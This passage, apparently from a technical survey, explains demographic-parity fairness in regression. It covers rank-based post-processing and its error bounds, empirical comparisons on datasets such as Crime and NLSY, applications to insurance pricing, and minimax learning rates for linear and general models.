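The jitter breaks ties, which are common with decision trees and other models that give many people the same prediction. In the earlier case, f̂ is 30 for everybody in group 1, while half of group 2 has 40 and half has 50. Without jitter, everybody in group 1 has rank 1 and gets 40, the average of 30 and 50. In group 2, the lower half has rank 1/2 and gets 35, so the groups' distributions differ. Jitter spreads group 1 evenly over all ranks, so half of its members get 35 and half get 40, as parity requires.

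Although the jitter is tiny, it can change a salary by 5 thousand when there are ties. If the company doesn't store the first draw, running the calculation again can also give the same person a different salary. For a model without ties, the jitter hardly matters.

The split makes a new person's estimated rank independent of the estimated quantiles, which the error bound below relies on, but it halves the data available for each estimate. The unlabelled records must also be separate from the training records. A model usually fits its training records more closely than new ones, so its predictions on the two sets can have different distributions. A company without spare unlabelled records can set aside some labelled ones and ignore their outcomes.

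### How close to parity the result is

Chzhen and colleagues prove that the expected KS distance between any two groups' adjusted predictions is at most

6/√(N + 1),

where N is the number of unlabelled records in the smaller of the two groups. This holds for any distribution of the data and any f̂, however bad.

The adjustment applies the same nondecreasing averaged quantile function to the estimated ranks in both groups. Whether an adjusted prediction is at most t therefore depends only on whether the estimated rank is below a threshold that is the same for both groups. Only errors in the estimated ranks can create a gap between the groups, though errors in f̂ or in the estimated quantiles still make the predictions less accurate.

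The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the expected largest error of a cumulative distribution function estimated from m records by √(π/(2m)). The rank half has m = N/2 records, so each group contributes at most √(π/N), and the expected gap is at most 2√(π/N), or about 3.5/√N. This is slightly tighter than the published bound. When the groups' samples are large, equal in size and free of ties, the expected gap itself is about 1.7/√N.

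| Unlabelled records per group | Published bound on the KS gap | Approximate expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | .60 | .17 |
| 1,000 | .19 | .05 |
| 10,000 | .06 | .02 |

Guaranteeing an expected gap of at most 0.05 takes about 14,400 unlabelled records from the smaller group. Extra records from the larger group don't help.

### How close to the optimum it is

A second theorem bounds the average absolute difference between the adjusted predictor and f0*. Up to a constant factor, it is at most the largest of

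b_n^(−1/2),  Σ_s p_s · N_s^(−1/2)  and  √(K/M).

The first term is the error of f̂. The second comes from estimating the groups' distributions, where p_s is group s's share of the population and N_s is its number of unlabelled records. The third comes from estimating the shares from M records. With two groups and 10,000 unlabelled records split in proportion to group size, the last two terms are at most 0.014 before constants. In most applications the error of f̂ will be larger than that, so improving the base model usually helps most.

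The theorem makes two assumptions. One is that large errors in f̂ are rare. At almost every point, the probability that f̂ differs from f* by at least δ is at most c · exp(−C · b_n · δ²), for some constants c and C. If the typical error of f̂ shrinks like 1/√n, b_n is proportional to n. Local polynomials, nearest neighbours and linear regression satisfy this assumption under suitable conditions.

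The other assumption is that the density of f* in each group lies between two positive constants. The upper limit matters because a small error in f̂ moves a person past many others where predictions are crowded. In the salary example, group 1 has 5% of its members in every interval of one thousand, so an error of one thousand changes a rank by 5 points and the fair salary by 1.25 thousand. The lower limit matters because neighbouring values are far apart where predictions are sparse, so a small error in rank becomes a large error in salary. It rules out normal distributions, whose density approaches zero in the tails. Chzhen and colleagues consider it strong and believe a weaker condition would be enough.

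### Exact parity on average

If one averages over all the unlabelled samples that a company might have drawn, instead of fixing one, the gap between two groups is at most 2/(N + 2), and zero if they have equally many records. Before anybody draws the data, a new person is equally likely to take any position among the m members of their group's rank half. With three members, the number below the new person is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/4 each. If the other group has ten members in its rank half, its ranks come in steps of a different size, and a small mismatch remains.

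Chzhen and Schreuder remove this mismatch with more randomness. They draw U uniformly between 0 and 1 and set the estimated rank to

(number below + U)/(m + 1).

This is uniform for every m, so parity holds exactly for any base model, data and group sizes. But it holds only on average over the unlabelled samples, and a company normally draws one sample and uses the resulting map for everybody.

In the worked example, the original procedure gives the lowest salary, 31 thousand, to everybody in group 1 with a prediction below 28, which is 40% of the group, and to everybody in group 2 with a prediction below 48, which is 60%. The randomized version, with the same twelve records and a fresh U for each applicant, still has a gap of 10 points at the worst cut-off. Another sample could favour the other group, and the differences cancel out over many samples, but not for applicants who all face the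 same map. With large samples, the gap for one fitted map is again about 1.7/√N, so the extra randomness is no substitute for more unlabelled records.

The newer analysis also gives a simpler error bound, in which the average absolute error of the adjusted predictor is at most a constant times the sum of the average absolute error of f̂, a sampling term and the jitter width. This bound needs no assumption about how rare large errors are, but the density must still be bounded below by a positive constant. The bound for root mean squared error is weaker because it depends on either the square root of the average absolute error of f̂ or the largest error of f̂ at any point.

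### Tests on five datasets

Chzhen and colleagues compared their method with five earlier ones on five datasets: crime rates in 1,994 US communities, grades of 20,649 law students, grades from a US survey of young people (NLSY), final grades of 649 Portuguese pupils, and first-semester grades of 5,000 university students. They repeated each test on 30 random splits, training on 70% of the records. Among the settings whose error was within 10% of the lowest, they chose the one with the smallest KS distance.

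The table shows mean squared error and KS distance for two of the datasets. The baseline for linear regression is a method of Oneto, Donini and Pontil. The baseline for random forests is an in-processing method of Agarwal, Dudík and Wu. *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (2024) describes this second method as apparently the gold standard among in-processing methods for this problem, though not computationally efficient.

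| Method | Crime: error | Crime: KS | NLSY: error | NLSY: KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | .033 | .55 | .153 | .73 |
| With Oneto's method | .037 | .14 | .156 | .50 |
| With post-processing | .041 | .12 | .203 | .09 |
| Random forest | .020 | .45 | .055 | .55 |
| With Agarwal's method | .029 | .13 | .065 | .07 |
| With post-processing | .033 | .08 | .070 | .03 |

In Chzhen and colleagues' comparison, post-processing had the lowest KS distance in every row and usually the highest error. They emphasise that the relative gain in fairness was larger than the relative loss of accuracy. On NLSY, for example, their linear version had 30% more error than Oneto's and 82% lower KS distance. But percentage changes in squared error and in KS distance are not comparable, and a company has to decide how much it values each.

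On Crime, the random forest's error rose by .013, about as little as exact parity allows. The average crime rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, was .35 in one group and .13 in the other, and the groups were almost the same size, so the least risk under parity, U(f*), is at least 0.25 · 0.22² ≈ .012. Agarwal's method raised the error by .009, which by the frontier formula is possible only if roughly a seventh of the original gap remains. The two methods therefore seem to differ mainly in how much disparity they remove.

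Post-processing did worse on the law-school data, where there was little disparity to remove. The random forest's KS distance fell from .11 to .02, but its error rose by 39%, from .046 to .064. Agarwal's method reached a KS distance of .04 with an error of .050.

Some of the KS distances are also suspiciously small. With about 600 test communities in the Crime data, even a perfectly fair predictor would have an expected KS distance of about .07, so the reported .08 is about as small as one can expect. The Portuguese data have only about 195 test pupils, so chance alone would give about .12, yet the reported distances are .02 for the post-processed forest and .07 for Agarwal's method. It's hard to see how fresh test data could produce distances that small, so the Crime results are a safer basis for comparison.

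### Frontiers on the Crime data

Chzhen and Schreuder returned to the Crime data with the randomized version. They used 50% of the records to fit the model, 30% as unlabelled data and 20% for testing, and averaged the results over 100 splits. For partial parity, they took a weighted average of f̂ and its fully adjusted version, with weights √α and 1 − √α.

The post-processed random forest had lower error than the post-processed nearest-neighbour model at every level of unfairness. It also beat a linear model with one intercept per group, which reduces unfairness by moving the intercepts closer together. The linear model did better than nearest neighbours at moderately low α, but it could not reach very low unfairness because moving the intercepts does not change the shapes of the groups' distributions.

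These curves measure unfairness by absolute distances, not the squared distances in U, so they don't test the exact frontier formula. Chzhen and Schreuder also checked two properties of f0* that randomization might disturb. The order of people within a group was approximately preserved, and the average prediction stayed the same to within a standard deviation of at most 5%.

### Post-processing against in-processing

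Comparisons like the one on Crime are hard to judge because the methods reach different levels of disparity. Cruz and Hardt (2023) identify this as one of two common errors in the literature in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. The other is comparing methods that start from different base models, which can make a better base model look like a better fairness method.

They corrected both errors in a study of 11,000 trained classifiers on six datasets, most of them from US census surveys. They used equalized odds as the fairness criterion and post-processed by choosing a separate cut-off for each group. To make the models comparable, they first "unprocessed" each one by choosing the group cut-offs that maximise accuracy with no fairness constraint. They then took the most accurate model and adjusted its cut-offs to meet each level of the constraint.

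This one model matched or beat all the others at every level of disparity, within 95% confidence intervals. It also took less computation, since one of the leading in-processing methods took about ten times as long to fit as its base model. However, on three of the five census tasks, a model trained with a pre-processing or in-processing method produced the most accurate scores, perhaps because those methods used more computation.

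Cruz and Hardt study classification on tabular data, and they note that post-processing can be suboptimal for some losses and predictors. But their explanation also applies to regression. If the base model is close to the best possible predictor, adjusting it gives nearly the best fair predictor. Fukuchi (2025) proves in *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* that post-processing can reach the minimax optimal error for regression under demographic parity.

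For linear regression with a penalty, the two approaches can even be identical. Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, prove this for generalized linear models, which include logistic regression. Let f_base be the ordinary least-squares fit. Its residuals are uncorrelated with every linear function of the features, so for any linear predictor f,

average of (y − f)² = average of (y − f_base)² + average of (f_base − f)².

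Only the last term depends on f, so training f with a fairness penalty has the same solution as minimising, over linear f, the squared distance from f to f_base plus the same penalty. Once f_base is available, the second problem can be solved without outcome data.

The equivalence holds only if the adjustment stays within the linear class, and leaving that class can reduce the risk. In the earlier example with one shared slope, a rank-based adjustment of the linear model satisfies parity with about half the risk of the best fair linear model. But the rank-based adjustment keeps f̂'s order within each group, so if f̂ ranks people badly within a group, the adjusted predictor does too.

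For neural networks, Ţifrea and colleagues train a small correction that they add to the base model's output. In their experiments, it had about the same trade-off between error and fairness as the corresponding in-processing methods, and it did much better when few records included group membership. A company can also use this method on a model that it bought from a supplier and can't retrain.

Combining the two approaches seems to add little. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) trained classifiers with an in-processing method until disparity fell below a threshold, then adjusted their outputs. The results were generally between those of the two methods used alone.

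On this evidence, post-processing is the sensible default for tabular data when the group is known at prediction time. In-processing is worth its extra computation mainly when a model's internal representation has to be fair, for example because other systems will reuse it.

### An application to insurance pricing

The method suits insurance because the prediction is an amount of money or directly determines one. Lim, Xu and Zhou (2026) add in *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* that most actuarial work on group fairness uses demographic parity because equalized odds is awkward when losses are continuous.

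Charpentier and colleagues adjusted the claim probabilities predicted for 7,973 men and 4,464 women in motor-insurance records. With logistic regression, a predicted probability of 10% became 9.83% for a man and 10.38% for a woman. With a random forest, the same 10% prediction became 8.92% for a man and 12.80% for a woman, so the base model affected the correction more than the groups' averages would suggest.

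They also adjusted predictions for age. Rescaling to equalise the average prediction would cut every young driver's probability by 26%, so 20% would become 14.84%. With logistic regression, the barycenter lowered a young driver's prediction of 5% to 3.61% but raised one of 20% to 21.82%, because older drivers of the same rank had predictions above 20%. The 20% became 18.09% with gradient boosting and 9.93% with a random forest. An insurer should therefore compare several base models before setting prices this way.

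As with the payroll, weighting each group by its size keeps the average premium constant, so the insurer still collects enough to cover expected claims. *Measuring and Mitigating Biases in Motor Insurance Pricing* (2023) counts this as a strength of the transport approach. But parity makes some people pay more than their expected claims so that others can pay less, and *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) warns that this can make an insurer less competitive. If the people who pay extra move to a cheaper rival, the remaining premiums no longer cover the claims. Ireland's private health insurers charge everybody the same premium within a plan, and the system relies on a scheme that compensates insurers for differences in risk.

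Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *α-Fair Insurance Pricing*, avoid subsidies between people with different risk factors. They compare only customers who are identical apart from the sensitive attribute, limit the ratio between the highest and lowest premiums among these customers, and require their premiums to cover their own expected claims. This protects solvency better than parity does, but if one group more often has expensive risk factors, its average premium will still be higher.

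Life and long-term care insurance prices depend on many predicted rates, such as the chance of becoming disabled at each age. Lim and colleagues note that an insurer must therefore decide whether to adjust the rates or the final price. They adjusted the rates by averaging each one over the racial mix of the policyholders, which narrowed but did not close the price gap between Black and White customers. Their method keeps other features from acting as stand-ins for race, which is a different aim from parity.

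The law may also rule out the barycenter formula. A 2004 EU directive requires gender-neutral premiums, yet the formula needs each customer's gender to calculate their rank. An insurer could satisfy parity across its whole portfolio and still break a rule against using gender to set an individual's price.

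## Minimax rates for linear regression under a parity constraint

A company that adjusts a trained model can measure the resulting error and disparity on its own data, but it can't tell from these measurements whether another method would have done better. Chzhen and Schreuder address that question by adding the limit α to the usual minimax problem. The lowest worst-case risk then depends on the error of learning f* from n records, which shrinks as n grows, and on the added risk from the fairness constraint, which does not shrink.

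### Valid methods

A learning method turns n labelled records into a predictor f̂. The company doesn't know which distribution produced the records, only that it belongs to some class, such as all linear models with normal noise. A method is valid if, for every distribution in the class,

P(U(f̂) ≤ α · U(f*)) ≥ 1 − η,

where η is a small failure rate, such as 5%, and the probability is over the samples the company might have drawn. The problem is to find the valid method with the smallest worst-case risk R(f̂).

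The limit is unknown because U(f*) depends on the unknown f*. A method that predicts the same number for everyone is always valid but has a large risk. A good estimate of f* with no fairness step is usually not valid, even at α = 1. In the population problem, α = 1 imposes no constraint, but an estimate can easily be more unfair than f* by chance.

### The general lower bound

Let r_n be the lower bound on risk without a fairness constraint. For every method, valid or not, the class contains a distribution for which the risk is at least r_n with probability at least q. Chzhen and Schreuder prove that for every valid method, the class contains a distribution for which

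R(f̂) ≥ max{ r_n, (1 − √α)² · U(f*) }

with probability at least q or 1 − η, whichever is smaller.

The proof has two cases. In the first, the fairness term, (1 − √α)² · U(f*), is at least r_n for some distribution in the class. Under this distribution, a valid method satisfies U(f̂) ≤ α · U(f*) with probability at least 1 − η. When it does, its risk is at least (1 − √α)² · U(f*), which is the risk of f_α*, the best predictor under the same limit.

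In the other case, r_n is larger than the fairness term for every distribution in the class, so the maximum is always r_n. Valid methods are a subset of all methods, so the unconstrained lower bound also applies to them.

The fairness term does not contain n because it is the risk of f_α*, which would remain even if the company knew f* perfectly. More data bring f̂ closer to f_α*, but f_α* stays at a fixed distance from f*. Chzhen and Schreuder compare this with robust statistics, where a fixed share of corrupted records can cause an error that more data do not remove.

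### A linear model with group shifts

To show that a method can reach this bound, they use their linear model with shared slopes and a separate intercept for each group:

Y = ⟨X, β*⟩ + b*_S + ξ.

Here ⟨X, β*⟩ is the sum of the p features, each multiplied by its slope, b*_s is the intercept, or shift, of group s, and ξ is normal noise with variance σ². The features are normal with mean zero and have the same distribution in every group. The weights w_s are the groups' shares of the n records.

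The distributions of f* in the groups then have the same shape and differ only in position, so U(f*) is the weighted variance of the shifts. Partial parity moves each shift towards the weighted average b̄*:

f_α*(x, s) = ⟨x, β*⟩ + √α · b*_s + (1 − √α) · b̄*.

Up to constant factors, the lowest worst-case risk in this model is the larger of an estimation term, σ²(p + K)/n, and a fairness term, (1 − √α)² · U(f*). With σ = 1, ten features, five groups and 500 records, the estimation term is 15/500 = 0.03. The table compares it with the fairness term at two levels of unfairness. With two equally large groups, U(f*) = 4 would mean shifts 4 noise standard deviations apart, and U(f*) = 0.25 would mean shifts 1 standard deviation apart.

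| α | Price if U(f*) = 4 | Records at which estimation error equals it | Price if U(f*) = 0.25 | Records at which estimation error equals it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 0.07 | 209 | 0.004 | 3,343 |
| 1/2 | 0.34 | 44 | 0.02 | 699 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 15 | 0.06 | 240 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 60 |

With 500 records and α = 1/2, the added risk from the parity constraint is more than ten times the estimation error when U(f*) = 4, so collecting more data would barely reduce the total risk. When U(f*) = 0.25, the estimation error is larger than the added risk, and more data would help.

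### Meeting a limit that depends on f*

The estimator starts with ordinary least squares, which gives slopes β̂ and shifts b̂_s. It then moves the estimated shifts towards their weighted average b̄:

f̂_τ(x, s) = ⟨x, β̂⟩ + √τ · b̂_s + (1 − √τ) · b̄.

The obvious choice, τ = α, violates the limit about half the time for any positive α. Let Û be the weighted variance of the estimated shifts. Since the features have the same distribution in every group, the unfairness of f̂_τ is exactly τ · Û, which the company can calculate. With τ = α, the predictor therefore meets the limit α · U(f*) only if Û ≤ U(f*), a condition that does not depend on α.

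Noise also inflates Û on average, because each estimated shift has its own error and these errors add about σ²(K − 1)/n to the variance of the shifts. In the example this is 0.008, which is negligible if U(f*) = 4 but about 3% of the total if U(f*) = 0.25.

The remedy is to replace Û by a value that is unlikely to be above U(f*). The square root of Û is a weighted standard deviation, so by the triangle inequality it differs from √U(f*) by at most

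√( Σ_s w_s · (b̂_s − b*_s)² ).

With high probability, this error is at most a margin m, which is proportional to σ√((p + K)/n) apart from a term for the confidence level. Chzhen and Schreuder's choice of τ simplifies to

τ̂ = α · (1 − m/√Û)²,

or zero if √Û is at most m. The unfairness of the predictor is then τ̂ · Û = α · (√Û − m)², and since √Û − m is at most √U(f*) with high probability, the limit holds.

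The margin requires the noise level σ. An upper bound on σ also works, but it then replaces σ in the rate. The theorem does not cover estimating σ from the same data. With 500 records and 15 parameters, the usual estimate from the residuals is typically within about 3% of σ, so this gap probably matters little in practice.

The correction is needed because the limit is relative. Under a fixed cap on unfairness, like Wang and colleagues', a company could calculate τ · Û and choose τ to meet the cap exactly, without knowing σ or U(f*).

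### Matching bounds

With the margin from the theorem, the corrected predictor meets the limit and satisfies

√R(f̂) ≤ 2(1 + √α) · m + (1 − √α) · √U(f*)

with high probability. The proof has three ingredients. Estimation error contributes at most m. Moving the shifts contributes (1 − √τ̂) · √Û, which equals √Û − √α · (√Û − m). And √Û is within m of √U(f*) in both directions. Substituting the worst values gives the bound.

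For the lower bound, Chzhen and Schreuder show that for any method, there are slopes and shifts for which its risk is at least σ²(p + K)/(1536n) with probability at least 1/12. They construct many parameter vectors in which some of the p + K standardised parameters are roughly σ/√n and the rest are zero. Any two of these vectors differ in at least a quarter of the parameters, so their predictions are a squared distance of order σ²(p + K)/n apart. A method whose error was always smaller could identify the vector that produced the data, but n noisy records do not contain enough information to do this reliably.

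The combined bound concerns the worst f* in the class. The shifts can be arbitrarily large, so for α < 1 there is always some f* for which the risk added by the fairness constraint exceeds the estimation term, and this f* alone is enough to prove the general theorem. To get a bound for slightly unfair functions, one can apply the argument only to functions with about the chosen level of unfairness. The estimation bound still holds because its proof uses only the differences between parameter vectors, so the whole list of vectors can be built around any set of shifts.

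The upper and lower bounds match in how they depend on σ, p, K, n, α and U(f*), but not in their constants. At α = 1, ignoring the confidence terms, the upper bound is 128σ²(p + K)/n and the lower bound is σ²(p + K)/(1536n), so they differ by a factor of almost 200,000. The average risk of the ordinary least-squares fit is close to σ²(p + K)/n.

The theorem's margin is also too cautious for small samples. With ten features and five groups, the result needs about 3,100 records to hold with 95% confidence, and the margin is still 0.46 at that size. If U(f*) = 0.25, and hence √U(f*) = 0.5, the predictor would then typically keep less than 1% of the unfairness it is allowed, so a company that asked for α = 1/2 would get close to exact parity.

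### Simulations

Chzhen and Schreuder simulated this model with σ = 1, ten features, five groups and 500 records. They set U(f*) to 25, 4 and 0.25 and repeated each setting 50 times. The balanced design had 100 records in each group, and the unbalanced one had groups of 5, 45, 100, 100 and 250. The theorem's margin made the predictions much fairer than necessary, so they used a margin of m = σ√((p + K)/n) ≈ 0.17 instead.

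With τ = α, the predictor exceeded the unfairness limit in almost half of the runs. When U(f*) was 0.25, its average unfairness was also above the limit, as one would expect from the noise in the estimated shifts. The corrected choice of τ consistently kept unfairness below that of f*, but its risk was higher for every α.

This extra risk depends on how the margin compares with √U(f*). The table gives approximate values for α = 1/2, calculated from the formula for τ̂ with Û = U(f*).

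| U(f*) | Share of the allowed unfairness that the predictor keeps | Fairness price if f* were known | Fairness price with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 93% | 2.14 | 2.52 |
| 4 | 83% | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 43% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Even the smaller margin is conservative. When the shifts are large compared with their estimation errors, √Û varies around √U(f*) with a standard deviation of about σ/√n, or 0.045, so a margin of 0.17 is almost four standard deviations. A margin below 0.17 would lower the risk and still meet the limit in most samples, but the published theorem would not cover it.

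Group sizes hardly affected the average results because the risk weights each group by its size. A group with n_s records has an error of about σ²/n_s in its shift, and multiplying this by its weight n_s/n gives σ²/n for every group. The errors within individual groups still differ widely. For an unconstrained fit to the unbalanced data, the expected squared error is about 0.22 for members of the group with 5 records and 0.024 for members of the group with 250.

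### Distance to f* and distance to the fair optimum

Risk measures how far a predictor is from f*. A predictor can also be judged by its distance from the best predictor that satisfies the constraint, which for exact parity is the exactly fair optimum f0*. *Demographic Parity Constrained Minimax Optimal Regression under Linear Model* (Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2022) uses this second distance, as does Fukuchi's later general theorem on post-processing.

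The linear model with group shifts shows how the two are related. At α = 0 the estimator is f̂_0(x, s) = ⟨x, β̂⟩ + b̄, and its risk splits exactly:

R(f̂_0) = U(f*) + E[(f̂_0(X, S) − f0*(X, S))²].

The cross term vanishes because the features have mean zero and the differences b*_s − b̄* have a weighted average of zero. The last term is the learning error, which is about σ²(p + 1)/n, or 0.022 in the example, because exact parity requires estimating only the p slopes and one average shift. This is less than the 0.03 of the unconstrained fit and does not depend on the number of groups.

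If U(f*) = 4, increasing the sample from 500 to 5,000 records lowers the risk by only half a percent, from 4.022 to 4.002, but lowers the learning error by 90%. A company deciding whether to adopt parity should look at the risk, because it includes the error that parity itself adds. Once it has chosen parity, it should compare ways to learn the predictor by their learning error. Judged by risk, a method with a learning error of 4 would still count as rate-optimal for that f*, because its risk would be about 8, only twice the minimum.

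A small distance to f0* also guarantees approximate parity. Since f0* has the same distribution in every group, the transport-plan argument from the proof for exact parity gives

U(f̂) ≤ Σ_s w_s · E[(f̂(X, S) − f0*(X, S))² | S = s].

The converse is false, since a constant prediction is perfectly fair and can be far from f0*.

### Slopes and feature averages that differ by group

Chzhen and Schreuder's model excludes two common sources of disparity. If pay depends on hours worked, the model's group shifts can represent a different base salary for women, but not a different hourly wage. The model also assumes that features have the same distribution in every group, so women and men must work the same hours on average. On real data, Chzhen and Schreuder had to subtract each group's average features before fitting the model.

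Fukuchi and Sakuma allow both differences. In their model,

Y = ⟨X, β*_s⟩ + ξ,

where each group has its own slopes β*_s. The features in group s are normal with their own averages μ_s, and they are uncorrelated with the same variance σ_X² in every group. The distribution of f* in group s is then normal with average ⟨β*_s, μ_s⟩ and standard deviation σ_X‖β*_s‖, where ‖β*_s‖ is the length of the slope vector. The barycenter of normal distributions is normal, with the weighted average of their averages and of their standard deviations. With population shares p_s as weights, the exactly fair optimum is therefore

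f0*(x, s) = L̄ · ⟨β*_s/‖β*_s‖, x − μ_s⟩ + Σ_t p_t · ⟨β*_t, μ_t⟩,

where L̄ = Σ_t p_t · ‖β*_t‖ is the average length.

For example, suppose there are two equally large groups with the same spread of hours. People in the first group earn 20 an hour and work 35 hours a week on average, while people in the second earn 30 an hour and work 40 hours on average. Under the formula, everybody gets 950 a week, plus 25 for each hour they work above their own group's average or minus 25 for each hour below it. Somebody who works 40 hours gets 1,075 instead of 800 in the first group, and 950 instead of 1,200 in the second.

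A learning method cannot satisfy parity exactly here unless it predicts a constant, because it doesn't know the groups' average features and has to estimate them. Fukuchi and Sakuma therefore require the largest W2 distance between any two groups' predictions to shrink at least as fast as n^(−κ), with high probability, for some κ between 0 and 1/2. Under this condition, they prove that the smallest worst-case distance to f0* is of order

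σ²B²Kp/n,

where B depends on the lengths of the slope vectors. The value of κ does not affect the rate. This fits the inequality above, since a predictor whose squared distance to f0* is of order 1/n already has W2 distances of order n^(−1/2). The case κ > 1/2 is open.

The number of groups multiplies p because each group has its own p slopes, which only its own records help to estimate. The error in group s is of order σ²p/n_s, and weighting it by n_s/n gives σ²p/n for each of the K groups. When groups share their slopes, all n records help to estimate them, and each group adds one shift. With σ = B = 1, ten features, five groups and 5,000 records, the error is of order 50/5,000 = 0.01 with separate slopes, and the estimation error is of order 15/5,000 = 0.003 in the shared-slope model.

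Fukuchi and Sakuma caution against comparing the two rates directly, because f0* differs between the models. The two values also measure distances to different functions, 0.01 to f0* and 0.003 to f*.

The factor B² has no counterpart in ordinary regression. Parity stretches the predictions of groups with short slope vectors and compresses those of groups with long ones, and the estimation errors scale with them. Suppose two equally large groups have slope vectors of lengths 1 and 3, so the average length is 2. Parity doubles the first group's deviations from its average prediction, which multiplies its squared errors in the direction of its slopes by 4. It multiplies the second group's by 4/9. The average factor is 2.2, and it would be 1 if the lengths were equal. B² must be at least as large as this average factor, and B must be at least the length of the longest slope vector.

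Their lower bound uses the same effect. They fix the length of each group's slope vector and make small changes to its direction, which leaves K(p − 1) coordinates to learn. The bound contains no term for differences in the groups' average features. Correcting for such differences may therefore not worsen the rate, but the question is open because the upper bound depends on how large those averages can be.

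Their estimator plugs estimates into the formula for f0*, using separate parts of each group's records to estimate the slope's length, its direction and the feature averages. The theorem requires about 1,800 records for ten features and five equally large groups, and 36,000 if the smallest group is 1% of the population. The result shows how the error scales with K, p and n, but its constants are far too large for estimating the error in practice or choosing a sample size. If σ, σ_X and the slope length are all 1, the bound on the squared error of a group's estimated direction exceeds 4, the largest possible value, until that group has more than 4 million records.

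### Groups with different spreads

Both models assume that the features have the same covariance matrix in every group. *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (Tierny, Charpentier and Hu, 2025) drops this assumption and models the features as normal, with a separate mean and covariance matrix for each group. The slopes are the same for every group, unlike in Fukuchi and Sakuma's model.

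For any linear predictor in this setting, unfairness is the sum of two variances across groups:

U(f) = Var(average prediction in the group) + Var(standard deviation of predictions in the group).

Tierny and colleagues split the first term further into the direct effect of group membership, the effect of differences in the groups' feature averages, and an interaction between them. The second term comes entirely from differences in the spread of the groups' features. Adjusting the shifts, as Chzhen and Schreuder's estimator does, leaves it unchanged.

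Removing the second term requires a different slope for each group. Suppose everybody earns 20 an hour and both groups work 38 hours on average, but the standard deviation of hours is 5 in one group and 10 in the other. Pay then has a standard deviation of 100 in the first group and 200 in the second, so U(f*) = 2,500 when the groups are equally large, despite the equal hourly rate. Exact parity gives both groups a standard deviation of 150, so pay changes by 30 for each hour worked in the first group and by 15 in the second.

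## Learning rates beyond the linear model

The minimax rates for linear regression were proved separately for each model, so they don't apply to neural networks. Fukuchi proved a single theorem that converts known rates for ordinary regression into rates for regression under demographic parity.

Let E(n) be the ordinary minimax risk with n records from one group. The fair minimax error uses the squared distance to f0* instead, covers n records in total and allows only consistently fair methods. A method is consistently fair if its predictor converges to one that satisfies parity as every group's sample grows. The theorem states that

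E(n) ≤ fair minimax error ≤ C · [L² · Σ_s w_s · E(n_s) + T].

Here n_s is the number of records from group s, C is a constant, and L is an upper bound on the steepness of the transport maps, which carry each group's predictions to the barycenter. T is the error from estimating those maps.

### Why parity cannot make learning easier

The lower bound comes from the case where all groups have the same distribution. Parity then requires no adjustment, and f0* equals f*. A fair method produces K predictors, one per group, which all estimate the same function. Their weighted average is an ordinary regression method that uses all n records. Squaring is convex, so the squared error of this average is at most the weighted average of the K squared errors. If the fair method had a worst-case error below E(n), this average would too, which is impossible by the definition of E(n).

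The proof of the lower bound does not assume that the method is fair, so the bound applies to every method. But it does not account for difficulties that arise only when groups differ. In a linear model with separate slopes for each of K groups, the lower bound is of order σ²p/n and the upper bound is of order σ²Kp/n. Fukuchi and Sakuma had already shown that the factor K is necessary. The general theorem therefore determines how the error depends on n but not how it depends on K.

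### The assumptions

The class of possible distributions must not assume prior knowledge about the groups. Any outcome distribution in the class must be able to occur with any feature distribution in it, and swapping the groups' labels must give another distribution in the class. The average of any two possible regression functions must also be possible, and outcomes must lie in a bounded range.

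The transport maps must have slopes between 1/L and L. Only the upper bound is a real restriction. The slope is always at least w_s, because the fair prediction for a member of group s includes w_s times that person's own f*, and the other groups' contributions never fall as f* rises. In the salary example with equal weights, the slopes are 1.25 in group 1 and 0.83 in group 2, so L = 1.25 is enough. But if nobody in group 2 had a market salary between 40 and 50 thousand, no finite L would be enough, because two members of group 1 with almost the same market salary, one ranked just below the gap and one just above it, would get fair salaries 5 thousand apart.

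The last assumption is a Poincaré-type inequality. For every smooth function g, the variance of g over a group's values of f* must be at most a constant times the average squared slope of g over those values. A gap in the values also violates this condition. If g is flat on both sides of the gap and rises only inside it, g varies across the group but has zero slope at every value in the group.

These conditions are weaker than the 2020 requirement that densities stay above a positive constant. For example, they allow each group's density to be bell-shaped and fall to zero at both ends of a bounded range. If these densities differ only by a shift and a stretch, the maps are straight lines.

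### Fitting the maps

Fukuchi's algorithm is a form of post-processing:

1. Split each group's records in half.
2. Fit a minimax-optimal regression method to one half, and call the result f̂.
3. Calculate f̂ for the other half and use these predictions to estimate a map T_s for each group.
4. Predict T_s(f̂(x, s)) for a new person.

Step 3 doesn't use outcomes, so unlabelled records are enough for it. The earlier method of ranking and averaging also follows this outline, but it computes the maps directly from the sorted predictions, so they are step functions. Fukuchi searches among smooth maps instead.

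The search works with potentials. The potential u_s is a convex function whose slope at x is T_s(x). The algorithm minimises

Σ_s w_s · (average of u_s over the predictions in group s)

over all potentials that satisfy a congruence condition, Σ_s w_s · T_s⁻¹(z) = z for every z. The condition expresses how the barycenter works. With equal weights, a fair salary of 37.5 thousand corresponds to market salaries of 30 and 45 thousand, and their average is 37.5.

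The minimum is at the true maps because of Young's inequality. Let h_s be the integral of T_s⁻¹ from 0. Then u_s(x) + h_s(z) ≥ xz, with equality only when z = T_s(x). If z is the true fair value of x, averaging over people and groups shows that the average of the potentials is at least the average of xz minus the average of Σ_s w_s · h_s(z). By congruence, this sum is z²/2 for every candidate, so the lower bound is the same for all of them, and only the true maps reach it.

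Because of the slope limits, a candidate's objective value exceeds the minimum by between 1/(2L) and L/2 times its squared error, so a candidate with a nearly minimal value also has a small error. By the Poincaré-type inequality, if two candidates have similar maps, the difference between their potentials varies little across people, so a sample gives an accurate comparison of the two.

The rate depends on how complex the maps are. Suppose that at level j the candidates have about 2^(bj) free parameters and come within a squared error of about 2^(−aj) of any map in the class. (The paper calls these two numbers α and β.) A finer level reduces the approximation error but raises the sampling error, which is about 2^(bj)/n. The two are equal when 2^j = n^(1/(a+b)), where both are n^(−a/(a+b)). With a logarithmic factor and unequal group sizes, the result is

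T = (ñ/ln ñ)^(−a/(a+b)), where ñ is the smallest value of n_s/w_s.

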